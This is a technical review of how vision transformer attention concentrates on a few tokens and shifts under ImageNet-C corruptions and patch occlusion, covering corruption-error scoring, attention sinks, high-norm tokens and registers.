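# Overfocused and unstable attention in vision transformers under image corruptions

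## Self-attention in a vision transformer and how corruption error is scored

A vision transformer is a neural network that recognises images by cutting each one into small square patches and passing information between them through an operation called self-attention. In many trained models, most of that information comes from a handful of patches, and adding noise to the image can change which ones they are. In *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers*, Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023) named this reliance on a few patches token overfocusing and proposed that it makes the models fragile when images are noisy or blurred. They based this on how attention is calculated and on results from a benchmark called ImageNet-C.

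### From an image to tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, a design from language processing, to images with as few changes as possible. The model cuts an image of H by W pixels into N = HW/P² patches of P by P pixels, so a 224 by 224 image in 16-pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each of these patches holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, since every pixel has three colour values. A learned linear map turns these numbers into a vector of fixed length, and the model adds a second learned vector, the position embedding, which marks where the patch was in the image. The sum, called a token, represents one patch inside the network. Without position embeddings, attention would treat the patches as an unordered set.

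Dosovitskiy and colleagues also put an extra learned vector, the class token, at the start of the sequence. It doesn't correspond to any patch, but it gathers information from the other vectors as it passes through the network. The final classifier takes only the class token as input.

The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has a self-attention step, where tokens exchange information, and a small two-layer network that processes each token separately. Each step adds its output to the token's existing value. ViT-Base, the smallest model of the original family, has 12 layers, tokens of length 768 and 86 million parameters.

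### Queries, keys and values

In the self-attention step, the layer multiplies every token by three learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. The dot product of token i's query with token j's key gives a score for how well the two match. Token i's output is then a weighted average of all the value vectors, with larger weights for higher scores. Stacking the queries, keys and values as the rows of matrices Q, K and V puts the whole computation in one line:

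Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the length of a query or key vector. Softmax raises e to the power of each score in a row and divides each result by their sum, so the row's weights are positive and sum to 1.

Softmax exponentiates the scores, so modest differences in score become large differences in weight. Suppose one token among 196 scores 5 and the other 195 score 0. The first gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 195), or about 43% of the weight. If its score rises to 8, it gets 94%. Dividing the scores by √d limits this effect. If the entries of queries and keys vary independently with a spread of about 1, their dot products have a spread of about √d, which is 8 for the vectors of length 64 in ViT-Base. Unscaled scores of that size would push nearly every row towards putting most of its weight on one token. *Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (Mao, Qi and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual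 reason for the scaling, that it prevents extremely small gradients and so stabilises training. Even with the scaling, a token can gain weight only if others in its row lose it, as *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2022) points out.

Each layer runs several of these operations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own learned matrices. ViT-Base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it computes 144 sets of attention weights per image. Each layer then concatenates its heads' outputs and mixes them with another learned matrix.

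Convolutional networks, the older standard design for images, combine neighbouring pixels or features with weights that stay fixed after training. Self-attention instead computes its weights from each image, so noise can do damage by altering both the information that tokens carry and the weights that determine how much each token contributes.

### Reading an attention map

The attention map is the matrix of weights softmax(QKᵀ/√d). For 196 tokens it is 196 by 196 (197 by 197 if the class token is included), and the entry in row i and column j is the weight of input token j in output token i.

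Each row of the attention matrix shows where one token gets its information. Its entries sum to 1, so a token that drew equally on all 196 tokens would have entries of 1/196, or about 0.5%. Each column shows how much one token contributes. Column totals can vary, but they average 1 because there are 196 columns and 196 rows that each sum to 1. A token that supplied 30% of every row would have a column total of about 59.

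When the grid is drawn as an image with high weights in a dark colour, a dark diagonal means that tokens mostly keep their own information. A dark vertical line means that nearly every row gives high weight to the same token. Guo and colleagues call a map overfocused when it has a few such lines and little else. They measure attention stability as the cosine similarity between the clean and corrupted versions of a map, which is 1 when the two patterns are the same.

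Their pictures average the heads of a layer into one grid, which is easy to read but blurs any differences between heads. A high attention weight also does not measure influence on the final answer. It is a share of an average, the value vector behind it may be short, and the layer adds the attention output to what the receiving token already carried. Models also differ in how they use the last map. With a class token, the classifier depends directly on a single row of it. Mao and colleagues instead average all the output tokens, so the classifier depends on every row, while Zhou and colleagues bring the class token in only for two extra layers at the top.

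### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

Most of the experiments on this subject train on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy on its uncorrupted validation images is the clean accuracy. To find out how far accuracy drops under ordinary damage, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 algorithmic corruptions to the same validation images:

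| Category | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each corruption type comes at five severities, from barely visible to extreme, which makes 75 corrupted copies of the validation set. The corruptions don't depend on the model being tested. An adversarial perturbation is a tiny change computed to fool a particular classifier, so it measures worst-case performance, while ImageNet-C measures average performance. Papers on attention use both kinds of test, and a model that improves on one may not improve on the other.

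Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich scaled the results by the errors of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. For a corruption type c, add up the model's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet:

CE(c) = 100 × (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

where E is the model's error and A is AlexNet's. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 CE values. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition. It is possible to do worse: SqueezeNet, a very small network, scored 104.4.

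Averaged over severities, AlexNet's error is 88.6% under Gaussian noise and 56.5% under brightness changes, two of the 15 corruption types, according to the table in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021). Guo and colleagues report CE values of 40.1 and 36.7 on these types for FAN-B-Hybrid, their main baseline, which implies that the model misclassified about 35.6% of the noisy images and 20.7% of the brightness-altered ones. The CE values are close despite the gap in error rates because AlexNet's error is also much higher under noise. An mCE over these two types alone would be (40.1 + 36.7)/2 = 38.4. This follows the original definition, which divides by AlexNet's error for each type before averaging. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (Paul and Chen, 2021) describes averaging the errors first and then dividing by AlexNet's average, which would give 38.8 here.

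An mCE is measured relative to AlexNet's error, so it is not a percentage of images. AlexNet's error averages about 79% over the 15 corruption types, so a one-point fall in every CE means about 0.8 more correct answers per hundred corrupted images, and a two-point fall means about 1.6.

The mCE also combines a model's initial accuracy with how much accuracy it loses under corruption. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, has an mCE of 76.7, far better than AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a relative mCE, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing. On that measure ResNet-50 scored 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet, so most of its apparent robustness came from its higher clean accuracy. Zhou and colleagues address this by reporting a retention rate, the accuracy on ImageNet-C divided by the clean accuracy. Any remedy that both raises clean accuracy and lowers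 mCE needs this check.

A model's training also complicates its score. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the benchmark's corruptions, and supplied four extra ones (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning. But vision transformers usually train with RandAugment, which applies random image transformations, and Mao and colleagues warn that it overlaps with ImageNet-C and may make comparisons unfair. When Zhou and colleagues switched a small vision transformer to a modern training recipe that includes RandAugment, its mCE fell from 63.5 to 57.1 with no change to its attention.

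Published scores for the same model also differ. Swin-T, a small version of a model described below, has an mCE of 62.0 in the tables of Mao and colleagues and 59.6 in those of Zhou and colleagues. FAN-B-Hybrid scores 45.2 in the paper that introduced it and 46.1 in Guo and colleagues' experiments. These gaps are about as large as many of the improvements claimed for new methods, so only comparisons within one paper, under one training setup, carry much weight. Some authors also use all 19 corruptions, as Paul and Chen did for their accuracy figures. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) still uses the 19-corruption version, sampling 100,000 images from it at each severity.

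### Three companion benchmarks

ImageNet-P, also by Hendrycks and Dietterich, turns each validation image into a short sequence of slightly altered frames. The flip rate is how often the predicted class changes from one frame to the next or, for noise, from the clean image. Dividing it by AlexNet's flip rate and averaging over ten kinds of change gives the mean flip rate, where lower is better. ImageNet-A, from *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), holds 7,500 unaltered photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. ImageNet-R, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), holds 30,000 paintings, embroideries, sketches and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Both are scored by accuracy.

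Comparing attention maps directly before and after corruption requires a benchmark that corrupts known images, such as ImageNet-C. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R can test whether a model handles unusual images, but they don't include a clean version of each one.

### The models that recur

DeiT is a plain vision transformer trained only on ImageNet, with heavy data augmentation instead of a larger dataset and, optionally, a second network as teacher. Swin computes attention only within small local windows, which it shifts between layers, so it needs less computation on large images. RVT, the Robust Vision Transformer of Mao and colleagues, combines components that helped in their robustness tests, including convolutions in the early processing of patches and average pooling instead of a class token. FAN, the Fully Attentional Network of Zhou and colleagues, adds attention over channels (the separate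 entries of the token vectors) to the usual attention over tokens, and its Hybrid versions use convolutions in the first two stages. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network without self-attention, included for comparison.

The table gives their scores at "Base" size. The figures come from Guo and colleagues, except DeiT-B's parameter count and its ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R scores, which come from Mao and colleagues.

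| Model | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE (lower is better) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B | 86.6 | 82.0 | 48.5 | 27.4 | 44.9 |
| Swin-B | 87.8 | 83.4 | 54.4 | 35.8 | 46.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.6 | 83.8 | 46.8 | 36.7 | 51.3 |
| RVT-B | 91.8 | 82.6 | 46.8 | 28.5 | 48.7 |
| FAN-B-Hybrid | 50.4 | 83.9 | 46.1 | 39.6 | 52.7 |

The size and robustness scores in the RVT-B row match the version that Mao and colleagues mark with a star, which includes extra augmentation of individual patches and position-aware attention scaling, their change to the attention formula. Their unstarred RVT-B has 86.2 million parameters and an mCE of 47.3. Guo and colleagues therefore appear to have tested their remedies on a model that already included an earlier remedy.

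ConvNeXt-B has no attention maps but matches RVT-B on mCE, so a model can score well on corruptions without attention. Swin-B beats DeiT-B on clean images and by eight points on ImageNet-A, yet its mCE is almost six points worse. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Swin's windows are the cause. Softmax weights must sum to one within each window, so a window with nothing useful in it still emphasises some unimportant token. This explanation is plausible from the formula, but they did not test it directly. Mao and colleagues came closer to a test by restricting a tiny DeiT to local attention. Its accuracy under adversarial attack fell from 22.3% to 21.0%, but its clean accuracy fell further, from 72.2% to 69.1%, so it is unclear whether the windows hurt robustness in particular or just made the model worse overall.

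## Concentration of attention on a few tokens

Guo and colleagues based their account of token overfocusing mainly on the last-layer attention maps of FAN-B-Hybrid, which show a few dark vertical lines on a pale background. Researchers studying other models, mostly with other aims, call similar lines attention sinks, and their work provides most of the evidence about causes.

### What the maps show

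Attention is overfocused when each output token draws on only a few input tokens and those few are the same across output tokens. An attention map with only a dark diagonal has the first property but not the second, because each row concentrates on a different token.

The concentration also appears before the last layer. *Supplementary Materials for "Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers"*, by Guo, Stutz and Schiele, shows attention maps for six of FAN-B-Hybrid's 16 layers. The lines become steadily clearer from layer 7 onwards, and the deep layers all favour the same tokens. Under Gaussian noise, attention shifts to a different set, as the next section describes. The pattern is more extreme in RVT-B, where attention often relies on fewer than 5 tokens, or about 2.5% of the image. The paper also reports it in DeiT.

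Attention is less concentrated in segmentation models, which label every pixel. The example is a FAN-B-Hybrid model for street scenes of up to 2048 by 1024 pixels, which produce far more tokens than a 224-pixel photograph. More tokens receive substantial weight in this model, though the lines in its attention map remain obvious. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of tokens. They did not test this by varying the resolution of a single model, and the segmentation model also differs from the classifier in its task and training images.

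They also write that the pattern holds across all heads, though the maps they print average the heads of each layer. Even so, if five columns hold 90% of the weight in the average map, the heads put an average of 90% of their weight on those columns, so they must largely agree on these five. Individual heads could still favor different columns among the five.

However, the 90% figure does not come from the colours. Guo and colleagues define overfocusing informally, by the visible lines, and set no threshold for it. The number they report, attention stability, does not measure concentration, since a map can stay stable or change under noise whether it puts all its weight on one token or spreads it widely.

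### Measuring concentration

Two simple quantities would fill the gap, one for each part of the pattern. The entropy of row i is

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ log Aᵢⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is the map's entry in row i and column j. With natural logarithms, e to the power of Hᵢ acts as an effective number of tokens: 196 for a uniform row and 1 for a row with all its weight in one place.

The top-k share measures agreement between rows. It is the sum of the k largest column averages of the attention weights. It equals k/196 when all column averages are equal and is close to 1 when k columns hold nearly all the weight. The table gives both quantities for maps in which every row has the stated shape. The maps with one shared column use the softmax examples from the previous section.

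| Map of 196 tokens | Effective tokens per row | Top-5 column share |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 196 | 2.6% |
| Diagonal only | 1 | 2.6% |
| One shared column with 43%, rest even | 40 | 44% |
| Five shared columns with 18% each, rest even | 10 | 90% |
| One shared column with 94%, rest even | 1.7 | 94% |

Entropy alone can't distinguish a diagonal map from an overfocused one. It is also sensitive to the many small weights, so a row with 43% of its weight on one token can have the same entropy as a row spread evenly over 40 tokens. Both quantities should be computed for individual heads as well as for the average map.

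Readers could borrow formal definitions from work on attention sinks. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) call a position s an ε-sink if every row in a chosen set gives it a weight of at least 1 − ε. They measure sink strength as the average weight in column s, which is the top-1 share when s is the strongest column. To count sinks in a large vision transformer, they relaxed the definition and counted a head if at least 90% of its rows put at least half their weight on the same token. The baseline model had 0.45 such heads per image, out of 368 in the layers they examined, and even fewer qualified under the strict definition. A layer's average map could therefore look striped even though almost no single head meets a formal test, and two groups could disagree about how common sinks are just because they chose different cutoffs.

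Another rule, from *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, labels a token a sink if its column total exceeds τ times the average column total. The survey gives τ = 1000 as an example from earlier work. No token in a 196-token map could meet that threshold, because column totals average 1 and cannot exceed 196. A threshold of τ = 20 would pick out tokens that supply more than a tenth of each row on average.

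### Why softmax favours a destination for spare weight

The usual explanation starts with the fact that softmax weights always sum to 1, so a head cannot give every token zero weight. Suppose a head has learned to gather information about wheels and the image contains none. All of its scores are low, but softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so subtracting 10 from every score leaves the weights unchanged. If the low scores are all equal, each of the 196 tokens receives 1/196 of the weight. The head then outputs the average of their irrelevant value vectors, and the layer adds that average to every token.

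To leave the tokens nearly unchanged, an attention head must produce an output close to zero. The value vectors could cancel out, but they would have to do so separately for every image. Training can more easily create one token with a value vector close to zero and a key that matches the queries for which the head has nothing to add. Those queries can then place their attention on this token with little effect on the output, which produces a vertical line in the attention map.

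Fesser and colleagues make this exact. Suppose that s is an ε-sink, that the head's output has length at most δ for every row in question, and that no value vector is longer than V. Then the sink's own value vector satisfies

‖vₛ‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

If a head puts 95% of its attention weight on the sink token and outputs zero, the sink's value vector can be at most 5.3% as long as the longest value vector. A head with such concentrated attention can therefore output zero only if the sink's value vector is close to zero, because the other tokens have too little weight to cancel a larger one.

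They then trained a small one-head model on artificial data in which some tokens had to pass through unchanged and others needed an active update. Tokens that needed no update put 99.3% of their attention on one position, and the others put 1.2% there. The value vector at that position had a length of 0.063, against 7.87 for ordinary tokens. Setting it to zero left the error at 0.019. Replacing it with an ordinary value vector raised the error to 0.50, which confirms that the attention weights could carry a large signal and that the near-zero value had kept the output small. Because the task required this behaviour, the experiment shows that softmax attention can learn such a sink but gives little evidence of how often image classifiers do.

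Su and colleagues trace the idea to language models such as LLaMA, where the first token often receives the largest attention weight in 98% of heads. The idea also resembles Zhou and colleagues' argument about Swin's windows.

If this explanation is right, a model with an explicit way to decline to attend should do better on damaged inputs. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) tests this in what appear to be language models by adding a "sink logit", an extra score for a dummy position that absorbs attention weight and returns nothing. At one corruption strength, the damage raised the prediction error of the ordinary 124-million-parameter model by 0.110 nats, compared with 0.021 for the version with the sink logit. The dummy position took 31% of the attention weight, and the share going to corrupted inputs fell from 36% to 20%. The paper attributes the entire gain to this shift.

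This complicates Guo and colleagues' view that concentration is a weakness, because weight on an empty destination does not go to noisy tokens. The important difference may be that the phantom lies outside the input, while a vision transformer without a spare token has to use an image patch, which noise can alter.

### High-norm tokens and registers

Some vision transformers do seem to repurpose patches in this way. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) investigates why the self-supervised model DINO gave clean attention maps that worked well for finding objects without labels, while its stronger successor, DINOv2, did not. DINOv2's maps had bright spots in the background, which coincided with tokens whose output vectors were roughly ten times as long as the others.

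In the largest DINOv2, with 40 layers, most patch tokens had a norm (vector length) below 100, and 2.37% exceeded 150. These high-norm tokens became distinct from the rest around layer 15. They appeared only after a third of the training run, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They occurred at patches that closely resembled their four neighbours, typically plain background, and were more common near the edges of the image.

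Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models on single tokens. These models correctly predicted the token's position in the image for 41.7% of ordinary tokens and 22.8% of high-norm tokens. High-norm tokens were also worse for reconstructing the pixels of their own patch. They were better for classifying the whole image, with an accuracy of 69.0% against 65.8% on ImageNet and 79.1% against 17.1% on a dataset of aircraft types. Darcet and colleagues propose that a large, well-trained model finds patches whose content is redundant, discards that content and reuses the tokens to store information about the whole image.

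"Vision Transformers Need Registers" adds a few learned vectors, called registers, to the input sequence and discards them at the output, so that the model can use them instead of patch tokens for internal computation. When DeiT-III, OpenCLIP and DINOv2 were trained with four registers, the high-norm tokens disappeared from the patches, and in DINOv2 the registers took on the large norms. One register was enough to remove the artifacts from the attention maps, and four added less than 2% to the computation.

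The benefits were mainly in tasks that use individual patches. Object discovery with DINOv2 on PASCAL VOC 2007, measured as the percentage of images with a correctly located object, rose from 35.3 to 55.4. DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.3% to 84.8%, and DeiT-III's stayed at 84.7%. OpenCLIP's object discovery got slightly worse, from 38.8 to 37.1. Its high-norm tokens appeared in the keys and queries but not in the values, so they drew attention but contributed almost nothing, as the empty-sink account predicts.

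### The neurons that create them

The position of these tokens can be changed in a trained model. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) tracked token norms through OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and found that the jump in norm came from the small two-layer network in layer 6. Strong attention to the same tokens followed immediately. Fewer than ten of that network's neurons were consistently very active on the affected patches. In DINOv2-L, the jump came at layer 17 of 24, with fewer than 25 such neurons.

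For each of these "register neurons", they then copied the highest activation to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The high norm moved to the chosen patch, and the attention of the class token moved with it. They could arrange the outliers in the shape of a heart. The same edit on randomly chosen neurons had no such effect, even with equally high activations. Within these models, then, the large norm causes the concentration of attention.

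A calculation by Fesser and colleagues suggests why attention concentrates on a few tokens. In a simplified head, a sink token's score grows with the strength of the query–key match along some direction multiplied by the token's length along that direction. A long token can therefore receive most of the attention without unusually large attention matrices. Most vision transformers rescale tokens before computing keys, which removes differences in length but keeps their direction. Jiang and colleagues found that OpenCLIP's register neurons add large values to the same few vector entries, so high-norm tokens probably point in a similar direction and produce similar keys.

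Silencing the register neurons altogether cut OpenCLIP's accuracy at classifying ImageNet images from text descriptions alone by about 20%. Moving their activations to one extra, untrained token kept that accuracy at its original 71.3%, and it raised DINOv2's object discovery score from 32.2 to 53.8, close to the 56.2 of a model trained with registers. The models evidently depend much more on having a high-norm token than on where it is.

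Another experiment, by Jiang and colleagues, is indirectly relevant to corruption. CLIP can misclassify a photographed object when someone writes another word on it. Moving the high-norm tokens onto the patches that contained the writing reduced the success rate of this attack from 50.5% to 7.5%, about the same as blanking out the pixels. A patch therefore loses its content when it becomes a high-norm token. This is harmless in a patch of sky, but if noise caused high-norm tokens to appear on the object itself, the model would lose information it needed. Nobody appears to have checked whether this happens.

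### How general the pattern is

Registers became popular on evidence from a few models, and Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the analysis on more models. They confirmed the main findings for the largest DINOv2 but not the claim that only large models have high-norm tokens. DeiT-III-S and OpenCLIP-B had them too, and OpenCLIP-B had at least as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-H. *Registers in Small Vision Transformers*, another reproducibility study, also found them in a small DeiT-III. DINO and the smaller DINOv2 models had none, so the training method evidently matters as well as size.

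Hierarchical transformers, which reduce their resolution in stages, behaved differently. In Swin, high-norm tokens clustered on meaningful regions instead of isolated background patches. In PVT, probes predicted the positions of high-norm tokens with 100% accuracy, the reverse of the original result. For these probes, Baxevanakis and colleagues defined outliers as the top 2% of norms in each model, so every model has outliers, even if its norms form a single smooth distribution. The Swin and PVT results may therefore partly describe the upper end of an ordinary range, though most PVT sizes did have two separate groups of norms.

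In DINOv2-L they found tokens that dominated the attention map without standing out in the map of output norms, and they proposed calling these high-attention tokens. The mismatch may be partly because they measured norms at the output of the final layer. Jiang and colleagues report that the largest patch norms in DINOv2-L drop in that layer, so their own analysis used the layer before it. The final layer's attention depends on the tokens entering it, so the norms of those tokens would be a fairer comparison.

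*Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that when the tokens that have grown massive are masked, other suitable tokens become massive in their place, in a roughly fixed order. The change under noise may therefore be mild, since a small disturbance could reorder these candidates and move the vertical lines to new columns while the computation stayed much the same.

### Empty sinks and broadcasting sinks

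There are two conflicting accounts of attention sinks. One is that a head puts attention weight on a sink token when it has nothing to add, and the other is that the sink stores information about the whole image for other tokens to read. Fesser and colleagues argue that both kinds exist and cannot be distinguished using an attention map.

They call an empty sink a NOP, after the computer instruction that does nothing. Its value vector is close to zero, so tokens that attend to it barely change. A broadcast sink has a value vector of ordinary length and adds roughly the same vector to every token that attends to it. They distinguish the two by comparing the length of the sink's value vector with that of other value vectors in the head, and by checking whether the update has a rank close to 1, meaning that all tokens receive the same vector up to scale.

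In the largest DINOv2, sinks in early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length, which fits the NOP account. Sinks in deeper layers had value vectors of normal length and updates of rank close to 1, which fits broadcasting. In DINOv2-L, some heads formed sinks on nearly 80% of images, while neighbouring heads never did. In three models, the class token was the main sink in early layers, and image patches were the main sinks in later layers.

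Interventions supported the division between NOP and broadcast sinks. Setting a NOP sink's value to zero barely changed the final patch representations, but giving it an ordinary token's value changed them a good deal. Zeroing a broadcast sink's value was disruptive, but replacing it with the value of a sink from a different image was much less so. The vector that broadcast sinks distribute is therefore largely the same for every image. This seems to conflict with the finding that high-norm tokens hold detailed information about the image, but a token may contain information that the head's value matrix does not pass on. Consistent with this, Jiang and colleagues found that in DINOv2 one token combining the largest entries of four trained registers reproduced most of their effect on other tokens (a cosine similarity of 0.83).

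A broadcast also does less harm than the striped map suggests. If every row puts all its weight on the same token, every token receives the same vector, so the differences between tokens do not change. Similar rows therefore do not by themselves make the tokens alike, although Guo and colleagues worry about this similarity and later penalise it with their diversification loss.

Removing sinks does not reliably improve a model. Registers mostly moved the sinks. In a DINOv2 with registers, most register sinks were empty and a smaller group broadcast information. Fesser and colleagues also trained a large vision transformer with gates that let a head switch off its output directly. NOP sinks fell from 0.25 to 0 per image, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. Adding a separate channel for shared information, with a penalty on sharing it through attention, cut broadcast sinks to 0.04 but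 lowered ImageNet accuracy from 60.2% to 54.9%. They also changed the initial scaling of the layers, which might explain some of that loss. Combining the gates with the channel gave 60.6% accuracy and 0.53 broadcast sinks per image.

### Are overfocused tokens attention sinks?

Overfocusing in RVT-B closely resembles the behavior of high-norm tokens in DINOv2. Both produce vertical lines in attention maps and involve a few image patch tokens in the middle or deep layers. The proportions are also similar, with fewer than 5 of 196 tokens in RVT-B and 2.37% of tokens in DINOv2.

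The definitions differ, however, on whether the tokens are informative. Su and colleagues require a sink to be uninformative, meaning that it receives far more attention than its content warrants. Guo and colleagues call the overfocused tokens important, but they infer this from the attention weights alone and do not report the tokens' norms, their value vectors or what their patches depict. Much of the evidence on high-norm tokens also concerns only the class token's row of the attention map, whereas overfocusing is a claim about all rows.

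No published study seems to have settled the matter by examining the same models. The register and sink studies cover DINOv2, OpenCLIP, DeiT-III, Swin and others, but not FAN or RVT. This gap matters because neither FAN nor RVT has a class token in its early attention layers, so any attention sink that forms there must be an image patch.

Existing diagnostics could test what the dark columns in FAN carry, which affects how to interpret attention shift. For each column, one could measure the token's norm as it enters the layer and the length of its value vector, then replace that value with zero or with the corresponding value from another image. If the columns are empty, a shift from one empty token to another does no harm. A shift between broadcast sinks that carry a fixed vector is also harmless, provided the replacement token carries the same vector. If the columns hold information specific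 to the image, a shift replaces the source of nearly every token's update, and the fragility that Guo and colleagues suspect becomes much more likely.

Training a FAN or RVT with registers would provide a second test. A register's starting vector does not depend on the image, so noise cannot damage it before the first layer. If overfocused tokens are sinks, the model should lose most of its vertical lines among the patches, and its attention should be more stable under corruption. If its attention became more stable but its mCE stayed the same, unstable sinks probably did not cause the errors.

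A short literature search found no ImageNet-C results for any model with registers, whether trained or added at test time. DeiT-III would be an easy model to test first. Darcet and colleagues trained versions with and without registers that have the same ImageNet accuracy, so better performance on clean images could not explain a difference in mCE between them.

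## How attention maps change under noise, blur and occlusion

Noise in a patch changes its token's query and key, which changes the attention scores. Softmax can then turn a moderate change in the scores into a very different attention map.

### A worked softmax row

If an attention row has four input tokens with clean scores of 4, 1, 1 and 1, softmax gives them weights of about 0.87, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. If noise then lowers the first score by 2 and raises the second by 2.5, the scores become 2, 3.5, 1 and 1. The weights become about 0.16, 0.72, 0.06 and 0.06, so most of the weight moves from the first token to the second.

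Attention stability treats the clean row a and the noisy row b as vectors and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = Σⱼ aⱼbⱼ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

For these rows it is 0.176 / (0.873 × 0.743), or about 0.27. The table applies the same disturbance in steps.

| Share of the disturbance | Scores | Weights | Similarity to the clean row |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 1, 1, 1 | 0.87, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 | 1 |
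| 10% | 3.8, 1.25, 1, 1 | 0.83, 0.07, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.999 |
| 50% | 3, 2.25, 1, 1 | 0.57, 0.27, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 75% | 2.5, 2.875, 1, 1 | 0.34, 0.50, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.61 |
| 100% | 2, 3.5, 1, 1 | 0.16, 0.72, 0.06, 0.06 | 0.27 |

Half of the disturbance barely registers, and the other half nearly destroys the similarity. The derivative of softmax explains the slow start:

∂Aⱼ/∂sₖ = Aⱼ(δⱼₖ − Aₖ)

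Here sₖ is the score of token k, and δⱼₖ is 1 if j and k are the same token and 0 otherwise. A token's weight therefore responds to its own score at a rate of A(1 − A). This is 0.11 at a weight of 0.87 and 0.01 at a weight of 0.99, so small changes hardly move a peaked row. The rate is highest, at 0.25, when the weight is one half, so the row becomes more sensitive to further noise as noise pushes the top weight down towards that value. Extrapolating from the clean row's derivative gives a first weight of 0.55 after the full disturbance, but the true value is 0.16.

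The ratio between two attention weights is e raised to the difference between their scores, so the top token changes once noise closes the gap between the scores. In this example the gap is 3, and two thirds of the disturbance closes it.

Halving every score, both before and after the noise, raises the similarity from 0.27 to about 0.65. This flattens the rows and also halves the noise in the scores, and the second effect matters more. If the clean scores are halved but the noise stays at full strength, the similarity is only 0.29. Flattening attention therefore may not make it much steadier unless the noise in the scores shrinks too.

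Every row of an attention map uses the same key for a given token, so damage to one key changes a whole column. If the map is overfocused and nearly all rows rely on that column, they all lose their main source of information at once. Other heads do little to compensate, because they tend to favour the same tokens. Guo and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.63 between the maps of different heads in the same layer of FAN-B-Hybrid.

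### Whole-image noise in FAN

Guo and colleagues measured attention stability in FAN-B-Hybrid on the whole ImageNet validation set. They compared the attention maps of each clean image and its corrupted copy, head by head in every layer, and plotted the distribution of the similarities. They describe the baseline's similarities as extremely low but show them only in the plot, and Gaussian noise is the only corruption they name. In their pictures of the last layer, the dark columns are in different places in the clean and noisy maps.

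The design's strengths are that it covers a full dataset instead of a few chosen images and doesn't average the heads, since averaging could hide changes in individual ones. But it pools all layers, so a low value could mean that every layer shifts somewhat or that a few layers shift completely.

The measure is also biased toward certain maps. Two perfectly uniform maps have a similarity of 1, and so do two perfectly diagonal ones, even if the model has misread the image. The similarity can drop much further for maps with a few dark columns. If a row puts 18% of its weight on each of five tokens, and noise replaces three of them with other tokens, the similarity drops to about 0.40. Stability scores are therefore hard to compare between models with different attention patterns.

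### Covering a tenth of the patches

Guo, Stutz and Schiele, in *Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity to Patch Corruptions*, damaged only part of the image. Their test model was RVT-Ti, the smallest RVT, with 10.9 million parameters and a clean accuracy of 79.2%. They picked 10% of the patches at random, about 20 of 196, and damaged the same patches in three ways. For one example image, the model's confidence in the correct class changed as follows:

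| Treatment of the chosen patches | Confidence in the correct class |
|---|---|
| None | 63.8% |
| Random noise added, at ImageNet-C's highest severity | about 61.3% |
| Patches replaced entirely by random noise | 17.3% |
| Small changes computed to fool the model | 3.1% |

Replacing a patch means discarding its pixels. With M as a mask that is 1 for the patches to keep and 0 for the others, and δ as noise drawn from a uniform distribution, the damaged image is

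x̂ = M · x + (1 − M) · δ

The paper's text gives the resulting loss of confidence as 56.5%, but the two printed values differ by 46.5 points. Either way, the contrast with added noise is large. Guo and colleagues suggest that a noisy patch still carries enough information for the model to relate it to its neighbours, while a replaced patch carries none.

For one other image, the similarity between the clean and occluded attention maps, averaged over layers, was 0.43. A histogram of the same comparison across the ImageNet validation set, with one random mask per image, shows that the shift is widespread.

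Accuracy also fell, ranging from about 60% to 75% across 100 random masks, depending on which patches the noise covered. The main text does not explain how these masks were pooled. If every image had drawn its masks independently, average accuracy over 50,000 images would barely vary between draws, so the spread probably comes from sharing masks between images or averaging over smaller groups.

Guo and colleagues write that the attention shifts have a direct and severe impact on accuracy. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that occlusion changes both attention and accuracy. Covering a tenth of an image also removes information, which would lower accuracy somewhat even if the model's attention stayed perfectly steady.

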